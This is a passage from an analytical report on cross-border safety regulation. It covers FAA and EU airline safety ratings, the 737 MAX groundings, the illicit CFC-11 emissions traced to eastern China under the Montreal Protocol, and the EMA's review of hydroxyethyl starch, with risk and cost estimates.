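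In Mexico, that pressure was strong but short-lived. As with the country's totoaba plan, the government worked hardest while the sanction was in force. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 on 25 May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 on 14 September 2023. Infobae's *México confirma evaluación por parte de agencia de EEUU* (2026) explains that during that period Mexican airlines could not expand in the US market, while their American competitors could. To regain Category 1, Mexico promised its aviation agency a bigger budget, but afterwards cut that budget year after year. When the FAA returned in August 2026, it reviewed 339 items and made 21 observations, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026). It planned a follow-up visit for December and a final result for February 2027.

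The FAA doesn't have to follow ICAO's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports that ICAO raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012 and accepted in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA audited India anyway the next month, downgraded it from Category 1 in January 2014, and restored the rating in 2015.

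The FAA has changed its policy on restricting a country's flights while an audit is under way. In Federal Register (2022), it announced that it would freeze flights at their current level as soon as it notified a country of a reassessment, before the reassessment was complete. It suspended this policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed a milder alternative, an asterisk beside the country's Category 1 rating, which would tell travellers that a reassessment had begun but would not restrict flights. Under the same proposal, the foreign regulator would receive written findings at least 15 days before a final discussion and could still avoid a downgrade by correcting the faults.

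The EU's list is harsher, because an airline on it may not fly to, from or over the EU. The European Commission decides whom to ban after consulting a committee of aviation safety experts from the member states. It can ban one airline for its own faults or every airline that a country has certified. Under the 2005 regulation that established the list, the Commission must disclose the main facts against an airline before banning it, and the airline can reply in writing and ask to present its case in person. In an urgent case the Commission can impose the ban first and hear the airline afterwards. An airline can also ask the EU's courts to annul the ban, whereas ICAO's procedure for safety concerns has no comparable appeal for airlines.

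Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* counts 154 banned airlines in the June 2026 update, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate supervision. The other 28 are banned individually. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced that Air Express Algeria had joined the list and that all airlines from Kyrgyzstan had left it. Kyrgyz airlines had been on the list since its first edition in 2006. ch-aviation reports that the country's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines as part of its effort to end the ban, which left only seven. The Commission also lists airlines that don't fly to Europe, to warn travellers. The warning appears to deter those who see it, since only 8 per cent of Europeans say they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, but just half know that the list exists.

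The latest US ratings, in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), put four of 84 entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator. EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) found that this April 2025 list was still current in November 2026.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2017

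Countries responded differently to ICAO's January 2015 audit of Thailand. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country met only 21 of the 100 criteria inspected. ICAO issued the significant safety concern because Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation had certified airlines to fly without properly checking that they met the requirements.

In late March, before ICAO had published anything, Japan and South Korea refused new routes and charter flights by Thai airlines but let existing scheduled flights continue. This harmed young budget airlines that were about to expand, such as Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot, much more than Thai Airways, which already had its routes.

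ICAO published its safety concern about Thailand on 18 June 2015. In October the Thai government replaced its civil aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December, but this had little immediate effect because Thai Airways had ended its last US route weeks earlier. On 10 December the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline.

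The new regulator then recertified the airlines one by one. On 1 September 2017 it suspended international flights by twelve airlines that had not yet passed. ICAO sent a team later that month and lifted the concern on 6 October 2017, nearly 28 months after publishing it. Thailand's own regulator imposed the suspensions that addressed the underlying problem, and foreign restrictions gave it a strong reason to do so.

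The US rating lasted much longer. According to the Thai regulator CAAT, the FAA began a new assessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings. Thailand resolved them by 12 March 2025 and regained Category 1, more than seven years after ICAO had lifted its concern. When several authorities impose sanctions, a sanctioned party has to satisfy each one separately.

### Whether the audits make flying safer

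ICAO says that fatal accidents have fallen well below the number it would expect if the best accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued. It rightly gives its audits only part of the credit, because aircraft, engines and warning systems improved at the same time. Repeat audits offer more direct evidence, and their results are mixed. Of 89 cases, 50 showed a higher score, by 21 points on average, while 39 showed the same or a lower score, with an average fall of 15 points.

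The FAA's figures look better. Its first assessments found two-thirds of foreign regulators deficient, but by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the list, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries that have had no air links with the United States for several years.

Audits also suit aviation because a badly supervised airline may fly for ten years without a crash, so a regulator who waits for victims will usually act too late. An audit looks for missing inspections instead. After a crash, the harm is concentrated and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. The central question in the 737 MAX case was how much evidence of that cause a regulator needs before grounding the aircraft.

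### The first crash and the FAA's estimate

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, in March 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to find out why.

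On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted movements of the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The directive did not name MCAS. Boeing meanwhile began redesigning the MCAS software.

The FAA also estimated that, if the aircraft was left unchanged, there would be at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Good Morning America gives that lifetime as about 45 years. The US House of Representatives' record of the hearing where the estimate became public dates it to 3 December 2018. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying, relying on the directive until the new software was ready. ProgramBusiness'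 *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) notes that the estimated risk was much greater than either Boeing or the agency had indicated in public.

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, most of which had not yet been built. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, that is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were flying between November 2018 and early March 2019, for a total of roughly 110 aircraft-years. On the FAA's estimate, the chance of another crash in that period was therefore only about 1 per cent, even without the directive.

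Weighing expected harm against the cost of suspension, as in the Tern example, would have supported the FAA's decision not to ground the MAX. Suppose that a crash kills 170 people, each life is worth 10 million dollars, and grounding an aircraft costs 10,000 dollars a day. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the expected loss is about 485 dollars a day for each aircraft, far below the cost of grounding it.

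The weak point was the estimate, which assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. US accident investigators later found that the pilots in both crashes had faced many alarms and alerts at once, which probably added to their confusion. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The fleet had by then flown roughly 300 aircraft-years and crashed twice. At that rate, the expected loss is about 31,000 dollars a day for each aircraft, three times the assumed cost of grounding. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they strongly suggested that the FAA's figure was badly wrong.

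### Three days in March

China was the first large country to act. On 11 March, the day after the crash, its regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX, on the grounds that two newly delivered ones had crashed soon after take-off. Indonesia grounded its 737 MAXs the same day. Meanwhile, the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the design airworthy.

On 12 March Singapore, Australia and Malaysia closed their airspace to the 737 MAX. The United Kingdom and several other European countries followed, and then the EU's aviation safety agency suspended flights across the bloc. India joined them late that night. The FAA said the same day that its review had found no systemic performance problems and gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It added that no foreign regulator had sent it data that would justify a grounding.

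On 13 March Canada grounded the aircraft after its experts compared satellite tracking data from the two flights and found similar patterns of climbing and diving. The United States followed a few hours later, citing refined satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

When the regulators disagreed over whether to ground the 737 MAX, nobody had yet read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders. The British regulator gave this lack of information as its reason for stopping flights, while the FAA treated it as a reason to let them continue. Their dispute, like the one over Cambodia's monkeys, was more about the burden of proof than about the facts.

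There was more evidence than the FAA allowed for. Suppose a modern airliner has a fatal accident once in 3 million flights. In the 132 days between the crashes, about 300 MAX aircraft flying four times a day would have made around 160,000 flights. The probability of an unrelated second crash in that time would have been about 5 per cent. A common cause was a much better guess than coincidence, even before anyone had looked at the satellite data.

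Grounding the whole fleet two days sooner would also have been cheap. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, so at 10,000 dollars a day each, it would have cost less than 8 million dollars.

### The return to service

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing had to rewrite the software so that MCAS compared two sensors and did not act if they disagreed. The new software also activated MCAS only once each time the sensors showed the nose too high, and pilots could now always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and provide a working alert for sensor disagreement. Pilots needed new procedures and simulator training, and airlines had to test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again.

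| Authority | Stopped flights | Cleared the aircraft | Its own conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Chinese approval of the design changes, full retraining of pilots, clear conclusions from the crash investigations |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Pilots may switch off a false stall warning; temporary ban on some high-precision approaches |
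| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | Pilots may switch off a false stall warning |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | The changes described above |

The European agency had announced in 2019 that it would approve the changes itself instead of leaving the decision to the FAA. It reviewed other safety-critical systems as well as MCAS, and got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of the data whose errors had triggered the software. It cleared the aircraft 70 days after the FAA did.

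China took more than a year longer than the United States to clear the 737 MAX to fly again, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Safety can explain only part of this delay. Chinese airlines had little need for extra aircraft during the pandemic, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. Europe is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus. A foreign regulator that is independent of a manufacturer may still have an interest in how well that manufacturer does.

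### When the home regulator relies on the manufacturer

A common explanation of the disaster is that mutual recognition fails when the home regulator depends on the company it regulates, and much of the evidence supports this. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes how Boeing employees did safety checks for the FAA, and how the FAA sometimes overruled its technical experts. Arkansas Online reports that the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not told regulators about important changes to the MCAS software and had presented it as a modification of an existing system, partly to make certification easier. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) quotes a congressional committee that blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by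 its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Under mutual recognition, one regulator's failure to catch a fault spreads to every country that accepts its approval. Suppose three regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them adopt the first one's result, the chance is one in ten, because only one review has taken place. If the manufacturer hides the fault, even separate reviews may all miss it, since they start from the same documents. European regulators had also approved the 737 MAX in 2017.

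But the explanation fits the certification in 2017 better than the decision to keep the aircraft flying in late 2018. By then the FAA knew about MCAS and had made an alarming estimate. Its mistakes were to trust the estimate's assumption about pilots and to keep the figure to itself. If the FAA had sent the estimate to other regulators in December 2018, they could have questioned the assumption or grounded the aircraft before the second crash. Under mutual recognition, the home regulator therefore needs to share its safety concerns as well as its certificates.

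### What the foreign reviews were worth

The events of March 2019 give good support to the hope that foreign regulators will correct a home regulator's mistakes at a tolerable cost. China and the others rightly grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, at a trivial cost, and by 13 March the United States was almost alone in letting it fly. Before the second crash, though, foreign regulators had corrected nothing, because they had the authority to act but not the information.

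The reviews before the aircraft's return are harder to judge. At 10,000 dollars a day per aircraft, Europe's extra 70 days cost about 70 million dollars for every hundred aircraft. China had about a hundred of them and cleared them 379 days after the United States did, a delay that would have cost 379 million dollars. If the lives lost in a crash are valued at 1.7 billion dollars, as assumed above, the European review was worth its cost if it lowered the chance of one crash among a hundred aircraft by about 4 percentage points. The Chinese review would have had to lower it by about 22 points. The European figure is plausible for an aircraft that had already crashed twice, but the Chinese one is hard to believe after two other authorities had examined the same repairs. Both reviews probably cost less than these estimates, because the pandemic had left thousands of airliners idle.

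Nobody can show that the extra conditions prevented an accident, but the option to silence a false stall warning does address one of the distractions the pilots had faced. The foreign reviewers were not fully independent, because they too needed Boeing's data and test aircraft.

Few countries could have carried out such a review. An authority needs engineers who understand flight-control software and a market large enough that the manufacturer will answer its questions. Most regulators have neither, and if all of them had insisted on a full review, Boeing would have had to explain the same repairs more than a hundred times. Two or three capable foreign reviewers probably provide most of the benefit if they see the manufacturer's test results and the home regulator's own risk estimates.

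## Ozone-depleting chemicals: the hidden CFC-11 emissions

Ozone-depleting gases spread through the whole atmosphere wherever they escape, and they damage the layer that shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet light reaches everyone, and the damage leaves no site for investigators to examine, whereas an air crash usually leaves wreckage and flight recorders. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has since ratified, therefore limits how much of each chemical its members may produce and consume.

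Manufacturers once used one of these chemicals, CFC-11, in insulating foam, refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developed countries had to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 2018 scientists found strong evidence that someone was still making thousands of tonnes of it a year. Emissions dropped sharply in 2019, but the treaty's members never found any country in breach.

### How the treaty handles a breach

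Under Article 7 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, governments report their production and trade to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out how a non-compliance case begins. One member can accuse another if it sends corroborating information. The Secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices while preparing its own reports. A country can also report itself when it has tried in good faith to comply and failed, and it has a reason to do so because the usual response is help.

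An accused country has three months to reply, though the Secretariat can allow more time. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten countries that the treaty's members elect for two years. The committee normally meets twice a year, tries to establish what happened and why, and looks for an amicable solution. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A country involved in a case can't help draft the committee's recommendations on it. The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference of all treaty members, makes the final decision.

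The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* starts with assistance, such as money, technology, training and help collecting data, and then moves to a caution. The most severe measure is to suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade, technology and funding. Because Article 4 restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, a member that lost its trading rights would in effect be treated as a non-member.

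Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it told the other members that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The members supported international aid for Russia but limited its exports of the chemicals, over its objections. They also required yearly progress reports, including details of its trade with other former Soviet republics and with developing countries. They later concluded that Russia had not complied in 1996 but had made considerable progress, and they kept further aid conditional on further progress. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*, Russia eventually named its suppliers and the countries that had received its exports in 1996. Some of those countries supplied their own figures, which the members could compare with Russia's.

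The members have also acted on much smaller breaches. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs, less damaging substitutes for CFCs, to a country that had not joined two of the treaty's amendments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* states that this put Russia in non-compliance, but that no further action was necessary because Russia had since tightened its rules. The members knew about the shipment because Russia had reported it.

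### Working out emissions from air samples

Nobody reported the new CFC-11 to international regulators, and governments declared only about 300 tonnes of production worldwide in 2012 and almost none in the next two years. The evidence came from air samples that US government scientists had been collecting at remote sites for decades. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been.

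The basic calculation treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Emissions add CFC-11 to the box, while ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere slowly destroys it. If G is the mass of CFC-11 in the air, E is yearly emissions and τ is the average lifetime of the gas, then

dG/dt = E − G/τ

The left side is the yearly change in the stock, which scientists can measure. Rearranging gives the emissions:

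E = dG/dt + G/τ

Scientists measure CFC-11 in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of its molecules in a trillion molecules of air. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10^20 moles of air, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, so 1 ppt is about 24.7 thousand tonnes of CFC-11. The table compares two years, using approximate concentrations and the 57.5-year lifetime that Montzka and colleagues used. The rates of decline come from *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the treaty's scientific panel.

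| | About 2007 | About 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | 245 ppt | 231 ppt |
| Destroyed each year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.26 ppt | 4.02 ppt |
| Measured fall each year | 2.0 ppt | 1.1 ppt |
| Replaced by emissions (the difference) | 2.26 ppt | 2.92 ppt |
| Emissions, in thousand tonnes a year | 56 | 72 |

A simpler model puts the rise in annual CFC-11 emissions at 16 thousand tonnes. Montzka and colleagues used a better model, which treats the two hemispheres and the upper atmosphere separately. They estimated that emissions rose from 54 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67 thousand in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes.

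The largest uncertainty in total CFC-11 emissions is the gas's atmospheric lifetime, which could be from 43 to 67 years. In the one-box model, the shorter lifetime gives emissions of 106 thousand tonnes in 2015, and the longer one gives 58 thousand. But the rise since 2007 is similar, at 14 thousand tonnes with the shorter lifetime and 17 thousand with the longer, because a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for both years by nearly the same amount. Scientists could therefore be fairly confident that emissions had risen without knowing exactly how large they were.

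Changes in the winds were a more serious problem for the estimate. Air high in the atmosphere contains less CFC-11, so if less of it sinks, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even when emissions are constant. Montzka and colleagues accepted that this could have inflated their estimate of the rise by as much as half. Chipperfield and colleagues describe later work that corrected for the winds and estimated the rise at 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes. The ±7 is one standard deviation, so the estimate is less than two standard deviations above zero and would not be convincing by itself.

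Other evidence also suggested that CFC-11 emissions were rising. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. Slower mixing could explain this only if air took 1.7 years instead of 1.1 to pass between the hemispheres, and measurements of other gases ruled that out. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn samples that were high in two industrial gases from eastern Asia also began to contain more CFC-11, a pattern that Montzka and colleagues did not find in samples from before 2013.

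A more innocent explanation was that the CFC-11 came from old foam. In 2008 the world's buildings, refrigerators and other products still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaks out over decades. For these leaks to account for the emissions, the share escaping each year would have had to roughly double in 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues thought improbable. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that old products caused part of the rise. They may be right, but old foam can't easily explain why global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes in 2019 alone, since old insulation would not suddenly stop leaking.

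### Detecting harm without finding victims

Atmospheric measurement largely solved the problem of detecting a diffuse harm, because scientists could measure the gas and estimate the damage without having to find victims. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that 120 to 440 thousand tonnes of unexpected CFC-11 had escaped by 2019, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. At worst, it will thin the layer by about 0.1 per cent on average. Doctors could never see an effect that small in their patients, and it would not show up in a clinical trial, which is how the harm in the next section's case was found.

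The method depends on unusual properties of CFC-11. Air trapped in old polar snow contains almost none of the gas, which shows that it has no significant natural sources. It also lasts long enough to spread around the world, so scientists can estimate the total from a few dozen stations. Physicists know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it. Most harmful products don't collect in one place where scientists can measure the total.

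Even so, detection took about five years. The rise began in 2013, and the scientists needed several years of data to distinguish it from ordinary variation in the weather. They also saw only part of the breach, because making and installing insulating foam releases only 25 to 45 per cent of the CFC-11 that factories produce. The rest is still in the foam and will leak out over the coming decades. The treaty's technical panel estimated that it would take 40 to 70 thousand tonnes of new production a year to explain the observed rise.

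### From a region to a factory

Scientists need stations downwind of a source to locate it. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in southern Japan, receive air from eastern China. Between 2013 and 2017, CFC-11 at Gosan sometimes rose 50 to 70 ppt above the background level. Researchers used weather records to work out where the air had been before each reading. They then compared many readings under different winds to estimate how much each region had emitted.

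The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced a substantial part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Ozone Secretariat puts the share at 40 to 60 per cent or more. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate it at 7 ± 4 thousand tonnes a year, or 60 ± 40 per cent, which is anywhere from a fifth of the rise to all of it. The increase in eastern China is well established, but these figures would make it hard to assign a precise share of responsibility.

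The source of the rest was less certain. A station can usually locate emissions only within about 1,000 kilometres, so existing stations do not cover South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia. China's station at Shangdianzi had produced no usable CFC-11 readings since mid-2011 because of nearby contamination. A 2022 study by US government scientists, which the Ozone Secretariat summarises, attributed 86 per cent of the rise to Asia as a whole and found that western and tropical Asia had probably contributed along with eastern China.

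Air samples are even less useful for identifying a particular factory. Suppose the wind crosses two foam factories 50 kilometres apart and reaches the station with 60 ppt more CFC-11 than the background. Each factory may have added 30 ppt, or one may have added all 60. Readings on days with different winds can separate sources hundreds of kilometres apart, but the weather models are too coarse to separate factories this close together. Rigby, Park and colleagues could not even tell which industry was responsible.

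That information came from investigators and reporters. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), the campaign group that also follows CITES, investigated Chinese makers of polyurethane foam, and in July 2018 EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* blamed illegal production and use in China. EIA (2021) described the illegal use in the foam industry as massive. The New York Times also reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. Both kinds of evidence helped with attribution, but they only partly solved the problem. The air measurements gave a region and an approximate amount, and the investigators identified an industry and some of the gas's users. Nobody could divide the total among the producers, as a court would have to do to make each pay for its share.

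### A crackdown without a finding

By 4 August 2018, 80 days after the scientific paper appeared, Chinese authorities had announced a crackdown on illegal production and use, according to Cooling Post, a trade publication. They identified and closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019). Global CFC-11 emissions were still about 70 thousand tonnes in 2018 but fell to 52 thousand in 2019, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes below their 2014–2017 average.

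The crackdown probably caused much of this decline, though some producers may have stopped earlier. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had already fallen around 2017. The region's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11, dropped sharply after 2016. At that time, only a small group of scientists knew about the problem.

The treaty's members acted more cautiously. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, from November 2018, they expressed serious concern and asked their scientific panel for a report. *Decision XXXI/3*, a year later, addressed ways to strengthen the treaty's enforcement. Neither decision found a country in non-compliance or imposed a suspension. Yet Russia's 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs had led to a formal finding of non-compliance, and the unreported CFC-11 production was probably at least 500 times as large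 each year.

The source of the treaty's evidence helps explain the contrast. Russia supplied the evidence against itself. Illegal CFC-11 producers do not report their output, so a government that doesn't know about them can officially report zero. Members accept that figure unless somebody can show it is wrong, whereas under CITES a country that can't account for its exports risks losing the trade. When the members met in November 2018, an accuser would have had a global estimate of emissions and a campaign group's investigation, but not yet the study that traced much of the rise to eastern China.

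That study appeared in May 2019. A member could then have made a stronger accusation, but China could have disputed its share of the rise, and the Implementation Committee could not have visited a factory without an invitation. With a three-month reply period and a committee report to allow for, the members could hardly have decided the case before their meeting at the end of 2019. Emissions had fallen by then, and because the procedure aims at an amicable solution, the members would have had little reason to punish a government that was closing the plants.

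It is also unclear what the members could usefully have suspended. China officially neither produced nor traded CFC-11 for foam, so suspending its right to do so would have changed nothing. Suspending its trade in other controlled chemicals would have hurt companies that obeyed the rules, as the broad CITES suspension of Mexico did. Cutting China's funding under the treaty might have weakened the inspections the members wanted.

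For these reasons, the decision not to pursue China was defensible, and the emissions did fall. But a formal finding could have come with conditions like those the members gave Russia, such as yearly reports and checks against other countries' records. Without a finding, there was no official account of who had made the CFC-11 or how much they had made. EIA was still complaining in 2021 that the scale of the emissions and the amount left in products were unknown. The case also doesn't show what the members would do if a government refused to act on such evidence, since China cooperated before they had to decide.

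### Monitoring since 2018

The members have since paid more attention to gaps in the monitoring network. The Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* lists four relevant decisions, starting with the 2019 decision. The later ones, from 2021 to 2023, call for better global and regional monitoring and a study of where stations are missing. The Secretariat still describes the gaps as significant. New stations downwind of industrial regions would mainly help trace emissions to their source, because global totals can already be estimated fairly well from the existing network.

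Better measurements can also clear a country of suspicion. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded from atmospheric observations that China had phased out CFC-12. A government that expects such a result has a reason to welcome monitoring stations on its territory.

A gap between reports and measurements has also appeared for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make certain refrigerants. The treaty now requires members to control its emissions. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*, from 2024, the members noted with concern that the air still contained substantially more HFC-23 than their own reports implied.

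## Medicines: the long dispute over hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors drip into a vein to replace lost blood volume. Large trials linked it to kidney injury and death in very ill patients, but nobody can say which patients it killed, because many of them would have died anyway. Scientists can measure CFC-11 directly in the atmosphere, but researchers could detect the harm from starch only by randomly assigning patients to two groups and comparing the deaths in each. The safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) first recommended a suspension in June 2013, and the European Commission ordered one in May 2022.

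### How the EU suspends a medicine

National authorities licensed hydroxyethyl starch country by country, but a safety concern about a medicine licensed this way can still lead to one decision for the whole EU. In an ordinary review, a national authority or the Commission refers the medicine to EMA. EMA's *Hydroxyethyl starch (HES) containing medicinal products* also describes an urgent procedure for safety problems that may require a suspension or another major restriction. A country that suspends a medicine on its own territory triggers an EU review. Aviation has no equivalent worldwide rule, so the countries that grounded the 737 MAX did not oblige others to examine the evidence.

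The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), made up mainly of experts from the national authorities, does the review. Companies answer its questions in writing and in person, much as AI developers have a right to be heard under the AI Act. Doctors and patients can also send in data. PRAC then recommends that the authorities keep, amend, suspend or revoke the licences.

After an ordinary review, a company that disagrees can request a re-examination. PRAC conducts this itself and must put a different member in charge, but it may consider only the data it had the first time. The urgent procedure has no re-examination.

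The recommendation then goes to a coordination group in which each national authority has a vote. If the group is unanimous, the member states carry out its decision directly. If it is split, the majority's position goes to the Commission, which consults another committee of member states before making a decision that binds every member state. Companies can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. National governments can therefore overrule the safety committee at two stages, and in 2018 they did so at both.

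### What the trials found

Starch molecules are large and leave the bloodstream slowly, so doctors should need less fluid than with crystalloids, the salt solutions usually used instead. The ultimate aim of either treatment is to protect the kidneys and keep the patient alive.

Two trials published in 2012 tested starch in intensive care. The Scandinavian 6S trial enrolled 798 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and randomly assigned them to starch or Ringer's acetate, a crystalloid. CHEST, in Australia and New Zealand, compared starch with saline in 7,000 patients, about 29 per cent of whom had sepsis. In both trials, doctors did not know which fluid each patient was getting. The table uses the counts in EMA's *Assessment report* (2018), except for the CHEST deaths, which come from the trial's publication.

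| Trial and outcome | Starch | Crystalloid | Extra cases per 1,000 patients (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6S, death within 90 days | 201 of 398 | 172 of 400 | 75 (6 to 144) |
| 6S, dialysis | 87 of 398 | 65 of 400 | 56 (2 to 110) |
| CHEST, death within 90 days | 597 of 3,315 | 566 of 3,336 | 10 (−8 to 29) |
| CHEST, dialysis | 235 of 3,352 | 196 of 3,375 | 12 (0 to 24) |

The last column is the difference between the two rates. For deaths in 6S, the rates are 0.505 and 0.430, so starch was associated with 75 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or one for every 13 treated. The standard error of this difference is

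√(0.505 × 0.495 / 398 + 0.430 × 0.570 / 400) = 0.035

and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the range of 6 to 144. The trial is good evidence that starch kills some septic patients, but poor evidence of how many.

CHEST is harder to interpret. It found no clear difference in deaths, and fewer starch patients than saline patients met the standard criteria for kidney injury (34.6 against 38.0 per cent). PRAC still accepted the dialysis result. The doctors who ordered dialysis did not know which fluid each patient had received, and a later analysis of blood tests and urine output suggested that starch patients' kidneys were getting worse. Critics questioned how the researchers had run CHEST, but an independent reanalysis confirmed the main results. Other researchers pooled the trials, which covered 10,290 critically ill patients, and found that the risk of death was 9 per cent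 higher with starch (range 2 to 17 per cent).

The manufacturers preferred the CRISTAL trial of 2,857 patients, which compared crystalloids with colloids, the class of fluids that includes starch. Slightly fewer of the colloid patients died within 90 days. PRAC was right to give CRISTAL less weight than 6S, because the doctors in CRISTAL knew which fluid they were giving and 30 per cent of the colloid group did not get starch.

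Even if the 6S estimate is exactly right, it can't show whether starch caused a particular patient's death. Of every 1,000 patients given starch, 505 died, 75 more than expected. If starch saved nobody, it caused about 15 per cent of these deaths, and a doctor who blamed sepsis for each one would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

Doctors reported few suspected cases to regulators, which the companies found reassuring. PRAC replied that emergency patients receive many treatments at once and that the harm may appear weeks later, so doctors would seldom suspect the starch. Ordinary hospital records can also be misleading, because the patients who have lost the most blood get the most starch and are also the most likely to die. PRAC concluded that only randomised trials could reliably show the harm.

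Such trials need about 13,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting 12 extra dialysis cases per 1,000. The double-blind trials in abdominal and heart surgery that PRAC reviewed in 2018 gave starch to between 19 and 104 patients each. Most found no harm, but they were probably too small to detect it.

### 2013: from suspension to restrictions

Germany's medicines agency requested the first review in November 2012, although the two main manufacturers, Fresenius Kabi and B. Braun, are German. On 13 June 2013 PRAC concluded that the risks of starch outweighed its benefits and recommended a suspension.

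Some of the companies asked for a re-examination. During the review, manufacturers had argued that many patients in 6S were already stable and did not need extra fluid, and that the starch group might have been sicker to begin with. According to EMA, PRAC answered that 84 per cent of patients in both groups were in shock when they entered the trial. Emergency admissions made up 27 per cent of the starch group and 24 per cent of the other group, a difference too small to explain the deaths.

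Meanwhile, several countries suspended or limited starch on their own. On 27 June the UK regulator announced that it was considering a suspension, which started an urgent EU review alongside the re-examination. According to EMA's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions for infusion*, PRAC finished both on 10 October. In the re-examination it confirmed its earlier position. In the urgent review, which could consider new evidence, it recommended restrictions instead, and these became the final recommendation. The companies therefore lost their challenge, but their product stayed on the market because of the review that the UK's proposed suspension had started.

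The restrictions, which the Commission made binding on 19 December 2013, banned starch for patients with sepsis or burns and for the critically ill. Doctors could still use it to treat sudden blood loss, for no longer than 24 hours, if crystalloids alone were not enough. The companies had to run new trials in surgical and trauma patients and study whether doctors followed the rules.

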